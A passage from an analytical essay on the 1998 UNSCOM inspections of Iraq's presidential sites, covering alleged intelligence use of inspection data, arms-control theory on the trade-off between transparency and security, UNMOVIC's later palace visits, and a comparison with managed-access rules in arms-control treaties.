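Gellman also reported, citing sources in Washington, that the CIA had told Duelfer about the operation so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere with it. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. If the sources were right, Duelfer knew of a secret American operation inside UNSCOM when the experts he led through the palaces told Iraq that its information was safe.

These two operations show that UNSCOM could not guarantee confidentiality, because its leaders apparently did not know everything their own equipment was recording. Neither operation shows that anyone passed data from the palace visits to American intelligence, and government employees told Gellman that the United States had abandoned the hidden antennas before December 1998.

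A UN panel on Iraq advised UNSCOM to use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

### What Ritter and others allege

An opinion article in The Intercept summarizes the claims of Scott Ritter, the American inspector whom Iraq had accused of spying. Ritter says the United States tried to use UNSCOM in a coup against Saddam Hussein in 1996. He also says that in UNSCOM's early years, CIA agents on an inspection team used GPS to record the exact position of military factories, which American cruise missiles hit soon afterwards. If the second claim is true, it is almost enough on its own to justify Iraq's objection to GPS.

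These remain allegations. Ritter worked inside UNSCOM and may well have known about such things, but he had also turned bitterly against American policy, and the article cites no document to support either claim. The American admissions of January 1999 cover only information from the inspectors, not help in planning a coup.

Ritter recalled that during ordinary inspections he looked through a logbook on how Iraq arranged the President's convoys and, at intelligence headquarters, examined records of how Iraq recruited and paid its agents. Even an honest inspector looking for weapons papers could learn from such a logbook how to ambush a convoy.

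### The targets of December 1998

For the campaign as a whole, there is fairly good evidence that inspection data helped planners choose targets. In *Operation DESERT FOX*, a study on the website of the US Air Force's Air University, Conversino (2005) writes that American and British planners benefited from the information UNSCOM had gathered over years about Iraq's weapons and security services. UNSCOM had recorded where certain factories kept machines that Iraq could not easily replace under sanctions. An attacker who wanted to delay the missile program would aim at those machines.

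The Intercept states that the Air Force confirmed the use of UNSCOM's data for targeting. If this refers to Conversino's study, the statement is too strong, because a scholar's analysis is not an official admission. But the study is consistent with what officials had conceded in January 1999 and with newspaper reports from that month. According to the Arms Control Association, those reports included the claim that information on Saddam Hussein's special security services helped Washington choose targets.

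Conversino gives a breakdown of the 97 facilities that the two countries struck:

| Type of target | Number |
|---|---|
| Air defence | 32 |
| Command and control | 20 |
| Security, including Special Republican Guard units | 18 |
| Weapons industry | 11 |
| Republican Guard headquarters and barracks | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 |
| Oil refinery | 1 |

Only 11 of the 97 were places that made or developed the weapons UNSCOM was looking for. Another 47, nearly half, were command posts, security sites and Republican Guard sites. The Pentagon said that some of these units helped to hide weapons, so the two categories are not clearly separate. Still, the 47 included the kinds of places that Iraq had called sensitive and said it was protecting from attack.

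It is harder to establish which of the eight presidential sites the strikes hit. An early report in Flight International listed Saddam Hussein's palaces among the targets but named none of them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Bomb damage assessment photo of the Abu Rajash Presidential Command and Control* (1998) shows a damaged building that the Pentagon captioned as a "possible" presidential facility. Abu Rajash is not one of the eight names in the memorandum's annex, though it could be a building inside one of the compounds. A Pentagon briefing on 18 December, in the USIS Washington File's *Transcript* (1998), listed security and intelligence sites, broadcasting transmitters and military headquarters.

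The United States had photographed the compounds for years and had bombed some of their buildings in 1991, so a list of damaged palaces is not enough to prove that Duelfer's survey guided the bombs. Aziz was probably right that information from inspections would help an attacker, but there is no good evidence that the visits of March and April 1998 supplied it.

### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Iraq's problem is a general one. States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though a deal would save both sides the cost of arming. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors may learn how to attack the state they inspect. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can prove it is not cheating by letting inspectors in.

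In their model, a host state might arm in secret, and a monitoring state might respond by attacking or by arming too. The host decides how open to be. More openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. A deal therefore requires enough openness to detect cheating, but not so much that the host becomes too vulnerable to attack.

The transparency requirement is that the host must expect to lose by cheating. In slightly simplified notation:

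δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

- λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects a round that has not succeeded.
- S is the value that a deal saves, and so the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward.
- W is what the host could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, and V is what it gets if the deal collapses.
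- k is the cost of arming, and δ is a number just below 1 that discounts the future.

The left side is the reward that the host risks losing, and the right side is what it hopes to gain. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, W − V = 50 and k = 1, and with δ close enough to 1 to ignore, the right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so inspectors must detect at least a third of attempts. If the host can arm faster, so that λ is 0.15, inspectors must detect about 59 percent of attempts.

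The security requirement limits how much access inspectors can have. If the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, it cannot credibly promise to keep it, and the host will not let the inspectors in. In the first example, deterring the host requires enough access to detect one attempt in three. If attacking becomes the better choice once access is good enough to detect one in four, no deal is possible. If that happens only at one in two, any access that detects between a third and a half of attempts will work.

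Coe and Vaynman prove that without the security problem, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. How bad the problem is depends largely on what else the host keeps in the same buildings.

Some scholars argue that the conflict between inspecting for weapons and guarding against spying was severe in Iraq. Iraq had made chemical and biological weapons before and still had the experts, so it could have rearmed quickly. American intelligence could not watch it well enough from outside, as Iraq's years of hidden programs had shown. Intrusive inspection could have established whether Iraq was rearming, as American-led investigators did after the 2003 invasion. But the United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and what inspectors learned could have helped that effort. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and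 he lived in them. The Special Security Organization was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and protecting him.

Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz that cites captured recordings of Saddam Hussein and senior officials discussing whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected with its leaders' security. Senior American officials mostly took the refusals as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq was trying to protect its leaders.

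The theory may understate Iraq's difficulty. In the model, a host that shuts inspectors out regains the military position it had before it let them in. But inspectors keep what they have learned after they leave. In December 1998, after UNSCOM had withdrawn, bombs fell on targets it had studied for years.

As one remedy, Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that inspects the host and reveals only whether it is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be roughly this, but it borrowed its staff and much of its equipment from governments, especially the United States. It offered Iraq only a promise to ignore unrelated information. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, which applies the theory to monitoring AI development, argues that such a promise is not enough and that the host should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed.

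### Security or pretext

The competing interpretation is that Iraq used security as an excuse to hide what it still had. Butler came close to saying this in January 1998, when he told the Council that Iraq seemed determined to withhold information and to stop UNSCOM from finding it. He had strong evidence of past deceit. According to his United Nations letter, Iraq denied until 1995 that it had ever run an offensive biological weapons program. It also denied making the nerve agent VX, then admitted to 260 litres, and UNSCOM later established that Iraq had made at least 3.9 tonnes.

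Fear of assassination cannot explain those lies, and it does not easily explain why Aziz refused to provide more documents for the technical meetings on Iraq's weapons. A production log would not have revealed where Saddam Hussein slept. Coe and Vaynman therefore go too far when they claim that, without the security problem, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections.

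They may also overestimate what Iraq could have gained by being open. In their deal, the United States would have given up sanctions and force in return for verified disarmament. But Conversino notes that in November 1998 Clinton said publicly that regime change was part of American policy. If a government expects its enemy to seek its overthrow whatever inspectors find, it has less reason to let them look, even if they can keep what they learn secret.

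For the presidential sites, however, the security explanation fits better. If Iraq had mainly feared that inspectors would find traces of weapons, it should have fought hardest over soil samples, which can reveal chemicals but not the layout of the President's residence. It let inspectors take the samples without difficulty, and at Tikrit it objected only to photographs of the sampling spot. It fought over aerial pictures, GPS and drawings of buildings, which are more useful for aiming a missile than for finding nerve gas. This evidence is not conclusive, because Iraq had a month to clear the sites and may have known that the soil was clean. It may also have been protecting its leaders in some rooms and its files in others.

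Inspectors who are refused entry usually cannot tell which of these motives is behind the refusal. When Clinton announced the strikes in December 1998, one reason he gave was that Iraq had kept UNSCOM out of the ruling party's headquarters. According to The Intercept, the CIA later concluded that Saddam Hussein had been in the building and that Iraq had turned the inspectors away to hide his location.

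## How long the right of access lasted

The memorandum provided for "initial and subsequent entries" to the eight presidential sites but set no number of entries or end date. Iraq took this to mean a short series of visits, after which the sites would close again. Annan and UNSCOM took it to mean that inspectors could return for as long as they had work to do in Iraq.

The difference mattered because UNSCOM had to get rid of the forbidden weapons Iraq already had and then keep watch so that Iraq did not make new ones. A few visits might be enough for the first job but not for the second, since a building that is empty in April can hold a laboratory by October. In the United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998), Butler called continuing access vital to credible monitoring. He wrote that inspectors might use the right more or less often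 over time, but that it "will be exercised".

UNSCOM had the better reading of the text. The entries were "for the performance of the tasks mandated", and monitoring was one of those tasks. Iraq had also asked for a time limit in February and then dropped the demand, so it had little basis for claiming that the final text contained one. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, Annan said on 16 April that the agreement was not "time-specific for one time only". He recalled spending more time on this issue than on others before he reached an agreement with Saddam Hussein himself.

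Still, the text does not contain the word "continuing", and two visits would satisfy "initial and subsequent". Perhaps the negotiators chose a vague phrase because each side could interpret it in its own way. The phrase helped to prevent an attack in February, but it delayed the argument by only about six weeks.

### The duty that Iraq refused

The argument resumed over a seemingly technical point while Duelfer and Amer Rashid, the oil minister, were drafting the note that recorded the corrected boundaries of four sites. Duelfer wanted the note to require Iraq to tell UNSCOM 24 hours before changing any part of a site. Without this notice, if Iraq built a new wall that took in a warehouse next to the Tikrit site, inspectors who came to search the warehouse under the ordinary rules might learn only at the gate that it was now part of a presidential site and that they needed diplomats with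 them.

Rashid asked Duelfer to leave out the requirement to report changes, according to Duelfer's appendix to Dhanapala's *Report of the Special Group established for entries into Iraqi presidential sites* (1998). Rashid said the requirement would imply a continuing right of access, which Iraq did not accept. His reasoning was sound, because UNSCOM would need to know about boundary changes only if it could enter the sites again. He added that Duelfer knew very well that Iraq had agreed only to visits of finite duration. Duelfer replied that long-term monitoring would require access and that he understood Annan to think so too. Settling the question was not part of Duelfer's mission, so he agreed to delete any reference to future procedures.

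This choice was defensible because the signed note still fixed the boundaries and gave Iraq no procedure for changing them, so UNSCOM could have argued that a new wall did not change them. But UNSCOM left with nothing in writing that assumed its return. Duelfer warned the Council that the matter "has only been postponed to the future".

Iraq let inspectors return to some sites during the first round. Dhanapala noted that Iraq readily agreed when bad weather or an unanswered question made a second look necessary. These returns were consistent with Iraq's position because they completed the first visit rather than beginning another. On 22 April Richardson, the American ambassador, said the Iraqis had announced that they would not allow repeat inspections.

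### The end of inspections in 1998

UNSCOM does not seem to have tested this refusal. Butler held about 14 hours of talks with Aziz in Baghdad in June. In *Report by the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission*, Butler (1998) wrote of a "new spirit of cooperation" since the memorandum. He and Aziz agreed on a schedule of work until 9 August. It covered missile warheads, artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and Iraq's declaration on biological weapons, but not presidential sites.

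The talks showed that rules on access to buildings could settle little. Aziz refused to put the extent of VX production, missile propellants or Iraq's past concealment on the schedule. In one case, Iraq admitted having documents that UNSCOM wanted and had shown them to UNSCOM once before, but now refused to hand them over because it had decided they were irrelevant. That dispute was about who judged relevance, so access to every palace in Iraq would not have resolved it.

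Iraq suspended cooperation with inspections on 5 August, four days before the schedule was due to end. In September the Council condemned the suspension and cancelled the review of sanctions planned for October. At the end of October Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM altogether, and the Council condemned that too. Both votes were unanimous, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iraq relented on 14 November under threat of American and British attack, but in December it turned inspectors away from the ruling party's headquarters. UNSCOM withdrew its staff, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. UNSCOM carried out no further inspections in Iraq.

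The presidential sites were not the main cause of this collapse. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a scholarly chapter that draws on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, argues that Iraq's leaders had come to believe that no amount of cooperation would end sanctions. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". On that view, Iraq would gain nothing by opening a palace a second time. Its leaders had some reason to believe this. Albright said in March 1997 that the United States disagreed with governments that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in October 1998 Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official American policy. Annan had promised only to bring the subject of sanctions to the Council's attention.

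The Special Group probably never entered a presidential site again. Butler's June report mentions no second visit, and Iraq suspended cooperation less than two months later. Voice of America's *Inspectors Complete First Unannounced Visit to Iraqi Presidential Palaces* (2002) called the December 2002 inspection of the Sijood site the first unannounced inspection of any presidential site. The Independent reported at the time that inspectors had visited Sijood, with prior warning and accompanied by diplomats, on their last mission before leaving Iraq in 1998. The warning and the diplomats fit the April round, though the reported timing might suggest a later visit.

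UNSCOM therefore had four months, from early April to early August, to insist on returning. Butler may have wanted to avoid another crisis over buildings he knew were nearly empty while Aziz was still willing to discuss warheads. That would have been a reasonable judgment, but it left UNSCOM's right to return untested.

### Resolutions 1284 and 1441

On 17 December 1999 the Council adopted resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favour, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, took charge of UNMOVIC. Its staff in Iraq, apart from aircrews and some support staff, were UN employees, which partly addressed Iraq's complaint that UNSCOM's borrowed experts served their own governments.

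Resolution 1284 left the special rules for presidential sites in place. UNMOVIC took over UNSCOM's part in existing agreements between the UN and Iraq, including the memorandum. This had no practical effect for nearly three years, because Iraq would not admit the new inspectors.

In the autumn of 2002, with the United States threatening war, Iraq agreed to let inspectors return. Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, who now headed the IAEA, wrote to an Iraqi official on 8 October to confirm practical arrangements. They noted that Iraq would open the places it had once called sensitive, but that the memorandum had set special procedures for the eight presidential sites. Both men still treated these sites as a separate case, more than four years after Duelfer had presented the first visits as a precedent for normal inspection.

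The Council settled the question on 8 November in resolution 1441, which gave inspectors access to presidential sites "equal to that at other sites", notwithstanding resolution 1154, in which it had endorsed the memorandum. Had the Council not overridden resolution 1154, Iraq could have cited it to demand that diplomats accompany the inspectors. The new resolution also let inspectors declare a zone around any site and required Iraq to stop all ground and air movement within that zone. Under the 1996 modalities, Iraq had been responsible for stopping movement at sensitive sites, and it had sometimes failed to do so.

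By then the special rules had existed for about four years and eight months, and inspectors had apparently used them for only one round of visits, which lasted eight days.

### UNMOVIC's visits to the palaces

UNMOVIC used its new rights within a week of starting work, when it visited the Sijood palace on 3 December 2002. According to the *Daily report on the activities of the UNMOVIC and IAEA inspection teams* by Iraq's UN ambassador (Aldouri, 2002), 18 UNMOVIC inspectors under Demetrius Perricos and five from the IAEA left their Baghdad headquarters at about 8:30 a.m. They reached the palace at 8:55, and some of them went to the rear gate. The head of the team asked for access at nine o'clock and received it two minutes later.

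The inspectors split into six groups and searched every building and a hall next door, while IAEA staff checked the rooms for radiation. They left at 10:30. The IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2002) adds that the team froze the site during the search, letting nobody leave but allowing senior Iraqi officials to enter. Voice of America's *U.N. Inspectors Pay Surprise Visit to Presidential Palace* (2002) reports that the inspectors apparently found nothing.

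Under the practice Iraq had insisted on in 1998, six groups working in separate buildings would have needed six diplomats, but Perricos had none. He said the new resolution overrode such agreements (Hanley, 2002, *Baghdad objects to palace inspection; inspectors say treading thin line, getting results*).

Iraq complained the next day. General Hossam Amin, its chief liaison with the inspectors, called the entry "unjustified and really unnecessary", though he said Iraq would not block visits to other palaces. In a written report, Iraq described Sijood as a place for Ramadan banquets, asked why inspectors looking for chemical and biological weapons had worn no protective clothing, and warned that UNMOVIC might become a "spying eye" for the United States, Britain and Israel. The question about clothing was fair. Perricos may have gone partly to show that he could enter, and Hanley called the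 visit a "brief but symbolic show of U.N. muscle".

Accounts of a second palace visit, on 15 January 2003, conflict. According to a news report from the time, later posted by Fox News (2015), inspectors spent four hours in a presidential compound called the Old Palace. Iraqi officials made them wait 15 minutes while seeking permission from their superiors. Perricos said he had lost nothing by the delay because his team was watching the site. He had chosen two office complexes because satellite pictures showed high walls and a double fence, the feature that UNSCOM's analysts had looked for in the 1990s. The official with the keys to four safes arrived after two hours, and the inspectors removed nothing from the safes.

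Arab News' *UN gets tough with Baghdad* identified the place as the Republican Palace. But the inspectors' spokesman said in a statement published by the IAEA (2003) that the team had searched government offices next to a presidential compound and had not gone inside it. He is probably the better source, since he had to know where the boundary was and the reporters were outside the gate. The team would have needed diplomats to enter the compound in 1998, but by 2003 inspectors had the same rights inside and outside it, so the distinction had no effect on the search.

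These two visits were a tiny part of UNMOVIC's work. The United Nations' *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites in three months, all without notice. Inspectors almost always got in promptly, and they never saw convincing evidence that Iraq had known they were coming. They had to record the function and contents of each building again at every site that UNSCOM had inspected before 1998. The laborious survey by Duelfer's team was by then nearly five years old.

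UNMOVIC found some violations elsewhere. A panel of experts it convened concluded that the Al Samoud 2 missile, which Iraq had declared, could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres. Inspectors also found some empty chemical munitions at military stores. Blix told the Council in June 2003 that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its forbidden weapons programs. He also cautioned against concluding either that unaccounted-for weapons still existed or that they did not, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003).

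### What the invasion revealed

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. According to a declassified CIA account, an American unit followed the troops, searching suspected weapons sites, and found no stocks. The Americans could also search the presidential sites, since their occupation authority set up its headquarters in the Republican Palace. Between 2004 and 2011 they recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions in Iraq, but these were left over from the 1980s.

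The Iraq Survey Group, a larger team of investigators, published its main report in October 2004. Duelfer, who had led the experts through the palaces, now headed the group. He had suspected Iraq for years, which makes the group's failure to find stockpiles more convincing.

None of this can show what was in the palaces in 1997. The failure to find a stockpile is fairly good evidence that Iraq was not keeping large numbers of weapons there. The failure to find files is weaker evidence, because Iraq could have moved or burned them long before the invasion. However, a CIA retrospective quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors* makes a large hidden archive less likely. It found that major concealment operations ended in 1995, after Hussein Kamel defected, and that the papers at the chicken farm were a "genuine attempt to come clean". The concealment documents that UNSCOM found in March 1998 fit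 this account, since they dated from 1993 and did not show that Iraq was still hiding things in 1998.

If Iraq had little to hide, it must have had other reasons to guard the sites. A popular explanation for years was that Saddam Hussein wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to suspect that he still had forbidden weapons. This may explain some of his behavior, but it doesn't explain the dispute over the palaces well, because Aziz undermined any such bluff by boasting on television that the inspectors had found nothing. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for the theory. It argues that Iraq held back information because it feared that each new admission would bring more punishment. That is a good explanation for the missing documents on old weapons programs, but a weaker one for the objections to a helicopter flying over a palace.

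The best explanation for the palaces is still that Iraq was shielding the organizations that protected Saddam Hussein, and the captured records support it. The Republican Palace contained his main office and, Arab News reported, offices of the security forces that guarded the ruling elite. According to Salon's *Do you think we are mad?* (2004), the Iraq Survey Group's report portrayed him as obsessed with his own security.

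These findings do not show that Iraq was harmless. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that there was no written plan to revive the forbidden programs once sanctions ended, but that Saddam Hussein's lieutenants understood this to be his goal. If so, Butler was right on the point Rashid refused to concede. Inspectors who found the palaces empty in April 1998 could not know how Iraq would use them after sanctions, and only a right to return could have addressed that danger.

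### What the special rules cost

The rules probably did not keep UNSCOM from finding weapons in the palaces, but that was luck, because nobody who agreed to them in 1998 knew what Iraq had. A country with something to hide would have had the same month to remove it and the same argument against a second visit.

Butler reported in April 1998 that verification had made virtually no progress in six months, and that if Iraq had intended this, it had largely succeeded. He blamed the crisis as a whole, not the rules that ended it. But the rules also required UNSCOM's experts to spend time preparing and making visits that were not meant to find anything. If Iraq had opened the presidential sites in December 1997, UNSCOM could have spent much of that effort on warheads and missing documents.

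Advance notice of the inspections may have hurt Iraq more than UNSCOM. If inspectors had arrived at the palaces unannounced and found working offices, bodyguards and no weapons, Aziz could have pointed to a result that was hard to dismiss. Instead, they found rooms that Iraq had emptied beforehand, so anyone who suspected Iraq could go on doing so. When the rules give a host time to remove evidence, even an innocent host has more difficulty proving its innocence.

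That suspicion seriously affected American intelligence on Iraq. Duelfer later wrote that inspections had largely disarmed Iraq but that nobody outside the country was convinced of it, and that American analysts assumed Iraq lied because it had weapons to hide. The CIA reached a similar conclusion about its own work in *Misreading Intentions*, a review dated January 2006. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research organization that obtained the review's release, it faulted analysts for failing to examine Iraq's deceptive behavior "through an Iraqi prism". An analyst who had done so might have concluded that Iraq closed its palaces to inspectors because Saddam Hussein feared for his safety.

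The evidence suggests that better access in 1998 would not have prevented the war of 2003. By the end of 1998, the United States was committed to removing Saddam Hussein, whatever inspectors found. By early 2003, UNMOVIC could enter any presidential site without notice or accompanying diplomats, and it had found no weapons in the one it is known to have entered. In January, Blix said that Iraq had given prompt access but needed to provide more evidence, and that his inspectors needed months to finish. They had to leave Iraq in March, shortly before the invasion.

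## How the 1998 rules compare with managed access in arms control treaties

By the time Annan flew to Baghdad in February 1998, governments had already agreed on three texts with rules for inspecting places that hold secrets unrelated to the inspection: the Chemical Weapons Convention by 1993, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text for wider nuclear inspections, in 1997. All three use the term "managed access". Annan's Procedures do not contain the term and lack most of what it means in the treaties, although the presidential sites seem an obvious case for it.

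### What the treaties mean by managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, the requesting member can choose any facility in the other country, declared or undeclared. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

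*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the rules from Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitution permits; some constitutions protect private property from searches. It may take measures needed to protect national security, but may not use them to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

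The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA look for nuclear work that a country has not declared. It exists partly because of Iraq. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, after the 1991 war inspectors found a large secret nuclear weapons program there that the IAEA had almost entirely missed on its annual visits to Iraq's declared sites.

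*Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a chapter of a briefing book on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reprints the protocol. Under Article 7, a host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making nuclear weapons. But the arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing what is needed to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

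The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions. Once the treaty is in force, its inspectors would search an area for signs of one. The host country may protect sensitive places unrelated to the inspection, and it makes the final decision about access. If it restricts access, it too must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means (CTBTO, 2023).

Of the three texts, Article 7 protects inspectors best because it sets a minimum that every arrangement must meet. The other two treaties mostly require the host to make an effort, so a host could try hard to answer the question, fail, and still claim to have complied.

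### Covers, samples and random choice

Suppose that inspectors suspect a pesticide factory of also making nerve agent, and that its owner does not want competitors to learn how it makes the pesticide. Part X lists measures that the host may take:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stocks and equipment, including computers
- log off computers and turn off data displays
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the Convention's lists, or what those chemicals break down into
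- ask the inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of the buildings, or of the rooms in a sensitive building
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas

The limit on samples is probably the neatest of these measures. With a test that shows only whether nerve agent is present, inspectors get their answer without learning the pesticide recipe. Similarly, the test-ban treaty lets the host restrict radiation measurements to the types and energies relevant to a nuclear explosion.

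Selecting buildings at random would have suited the presidential sites. Duelfer's teams had about seven minutes for each of 1,058 buildings. If they had picked 100 at random, they could have spent an hour and a quarter in each. They would have had about an 87 percent chance of picking at least one building with hidden files if Iraq had used 20 buildings, but less than a 10 percent chance if it had put everything in one. The method also works only if nobody removes the files beforehand or moves them after the inspectors choose.

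The host must try to show that anything it has covered or closed is not being used for chemical weapons. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors may not seek or record information that is clearly unrelated to the alleged violation. Their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, so the accusing state will learn if the host covers a whole building and offers nothing in return. However, Part X gives no one on the site the power to overrule the host.

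These tools work best if a violation leaves physical traces that inspectors can separate from the secret. They are much harder to apply to files. Iraq used the first measure on the list, removing papers from offices, at the palaces. In a chemical factory this does limited harm, because inspectors can still sample the equipment, but at the palaces the papers were what UNSCOM most wanted to find. Iraq could have let inspectors pick some of the removed boxes at random and read the files with the names covered, but it would still have struggled to prove that it had produced all the boxes.

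### How long inspectors may have to wait

Part X sets a deadline for each step, so that a host cannot negotiate forever. At a site that the host has not declared, and with the minimum notice, the latest permitted times are:

1. **Hour 0:** The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect.
2. **Hour 12:** The inspectors arrive at an agreed point of entry, usually an airport.
3. **Hour 24:** The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site.
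4. **Hour 36:** Talks at the point of entry about the site's perimeter end.
5. **Hour 48:** The host has brought the inspectors to the perimeter, where they begin monitoring the exits and may take samples.
6. **Hour 120:** The host lets them in.

The inspection can then last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. Access to most declared facilities is faster. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of its arrival in the country, and the briefing before entry may take no more than three hours.

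Five days is long enough to destroy or remove documents. In September 1997, Iraqis burned documents during a 50-minute wait. Under Part X, a host has two days before inspectors reach the exits. Inspectors may then search departing trucks, subject to managed access, but not people or private cars, so an official could take files out by car. The delay matters less for chemical weapons, because a factory is hard to move and may retain traces of what it made.

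The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice and states its reasons. If its inspectors are already visiting a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours would leave a host little time to dismantle equipment.

The test-ban treaty allows more time. The host must let work begin within 72 hours of the inspectors' arrival, but it can keep most buildings closed through the first phase, which can last up to 25 days. With extensions, an inspection can take 130 days. The extra time is reasonable when inspectors are looking for signs of an underground explosion, because the host cannot move the cavity the explosion left.

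The Procedures set no minimum notice and no period for negotiation, so on paper they were stricter than any of the treaties.

### The presidential-site rules beside the treaties

| Element | In the treaties | In the 1998 Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Host's right to shield things | Yes, with lists of measures in the chemical and test-ban treaties | None; inspectors only had to consider Iraq's remarks about entering a building |
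| Duty to offer alternatives | Yes, though mostly a duty to make an effort | None |
| Who decides about a room | Both sides negotiate (chemical); the host decides (test ban); both sides arrange it, above a minimum (IAEA) | The inspectors |
| Limits on recording | Relevant facts only (chemical and test ban); rules on confidentiality (IAEA) | None |
| Timing | Fixed notice or deadlines | UNSCOM or the IAEA chose when to give notice |
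| Outside witnesses | An observer from the accusing state (chemical and test ban) | At least two diplomats, appointed by Annan |

The diplomats at the 1998 inspections were there largely to reassure the host. In a challenge inspection, the observer instead represents the accusing state, which wants to know that the inspectors are being thorough. The observer can make recommendations to the inspectors and contact the accusing state's embassy throughout, but the host decides how much of the site the observer sees.

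The chemical treaty also bars nationals of the accusing state and of the host state from the inspection team. Under that rule, Duelfer could not have led an inspection the United States had requested. Governments seem to want neutral inspectors when one of them accuses another. In *Who Watches?*, a short research project on 31 arms control agreements, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found that international bodies carried out nine of the 13 types of challenge inspection, but only 21 percent of all types of verification.

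The closest equivalent to a presidential site is the test-ban treaty's "restricted-access site". A host may declare sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. Iraq's eight sites covered 31.5 square kilometres, within the total limit, but Radwaniyah alone covered 17.8, more than four times the limit for a single site. Iraq could have got around this by dividing Radwaniyah into five sites, since the treaty requires only 20 metres between them. Like the 1996 modalities, the treaty also lets a host declare a site when inspectors ask to enter it. But inspectors may put equipment up to the boundary and look at all the open ground inside. If they credibly demonstrate that they cannot finish their work from outside, the host must let some of them in for specific tasks.

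The treaty also covers flights and photographs, the subjects of two of the worst disputes at the palaces. Inspectors may fly over the area for up to 12 hours in total, with up to four inspectors and two of the host's representatives on board. The host can restrict flights over sensitive places, but if this hinders the inspection, it must try to offer an alternative. On the ground, the host can provide its own photographer, examine every photograph, and keep those that show sensitive places unrelated to the inspection. Under these rules, Duelfer would have had a clear right to a flight, and Iraq could have kept some of his pictures. The chemical treaty would have helped him less, because it lets the host decide on aerial access.

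The Additional Protocol also requires the kind of updates that Amer Rashid, the Iraqi oil minister, refused to promise. A country must give the IAEA a map of each declared nuclear site and a general description of every building on it, and must report changes by 15 May each year.

### Whether the 1998 rules were managed access

The 1998 rules can reasonably be called managed access. Paragraph 17 of the Procedures required inspectors to consider Iraq's objections to entering a building, much as Part X requires them to consider a host's suggestions. It also required that this not impede their work, a condition that resembles the minimum in Article 7. The visits also included some of the restrictions that the treaties describe. For example, the limit of four people in parts of the Republican Palace compound resembles one that Part X permits in exceptional cases.

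However, Iraq had no right to any such restriction and had to bargain for it each time. The inspectors were in one way worse off than under Part X, which would have required Iraq to try to show that it was not using the closed parts of the Republican Palace for weapons. The Procedures required nothing from Iraq in return for a concession, so the inspectors could either insist on full access and risk restarting the crisis, or accept less access and receive no other evidence.

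Annan had a good reason for leaving out a right to shield objects from inspectors. The Security Council had demanded unrestricted access, and letting Iraq cover even a filing cabinet would have narrowed that demand. The governments that negotiated the arms control treaties, by contrast, expected to host inspections as well as request them, so they wanted to protect their own secrets.

A formal right to shield things would probably have helped only somewhat. A rule about photographs would have addressed one of Iraq's main fears better than two diplomats could. But Iraq had used the 1996 modalities to delay inspectors, and it could have used a list of things it was allowed to cover in the same way. The Procedures are best described as rules for full access with witnesses. The visits themselves came closer to managed access, but without the host's duty to address inspectors' concerns by other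 means, which makes managed access worth accepting for inspectors.

### How the treaty rules have fared

Nobody has tested Part X on an unwilling host. By July 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention entered into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The Convention had 193 members in December 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, so low membership does not explain the lack of requests.

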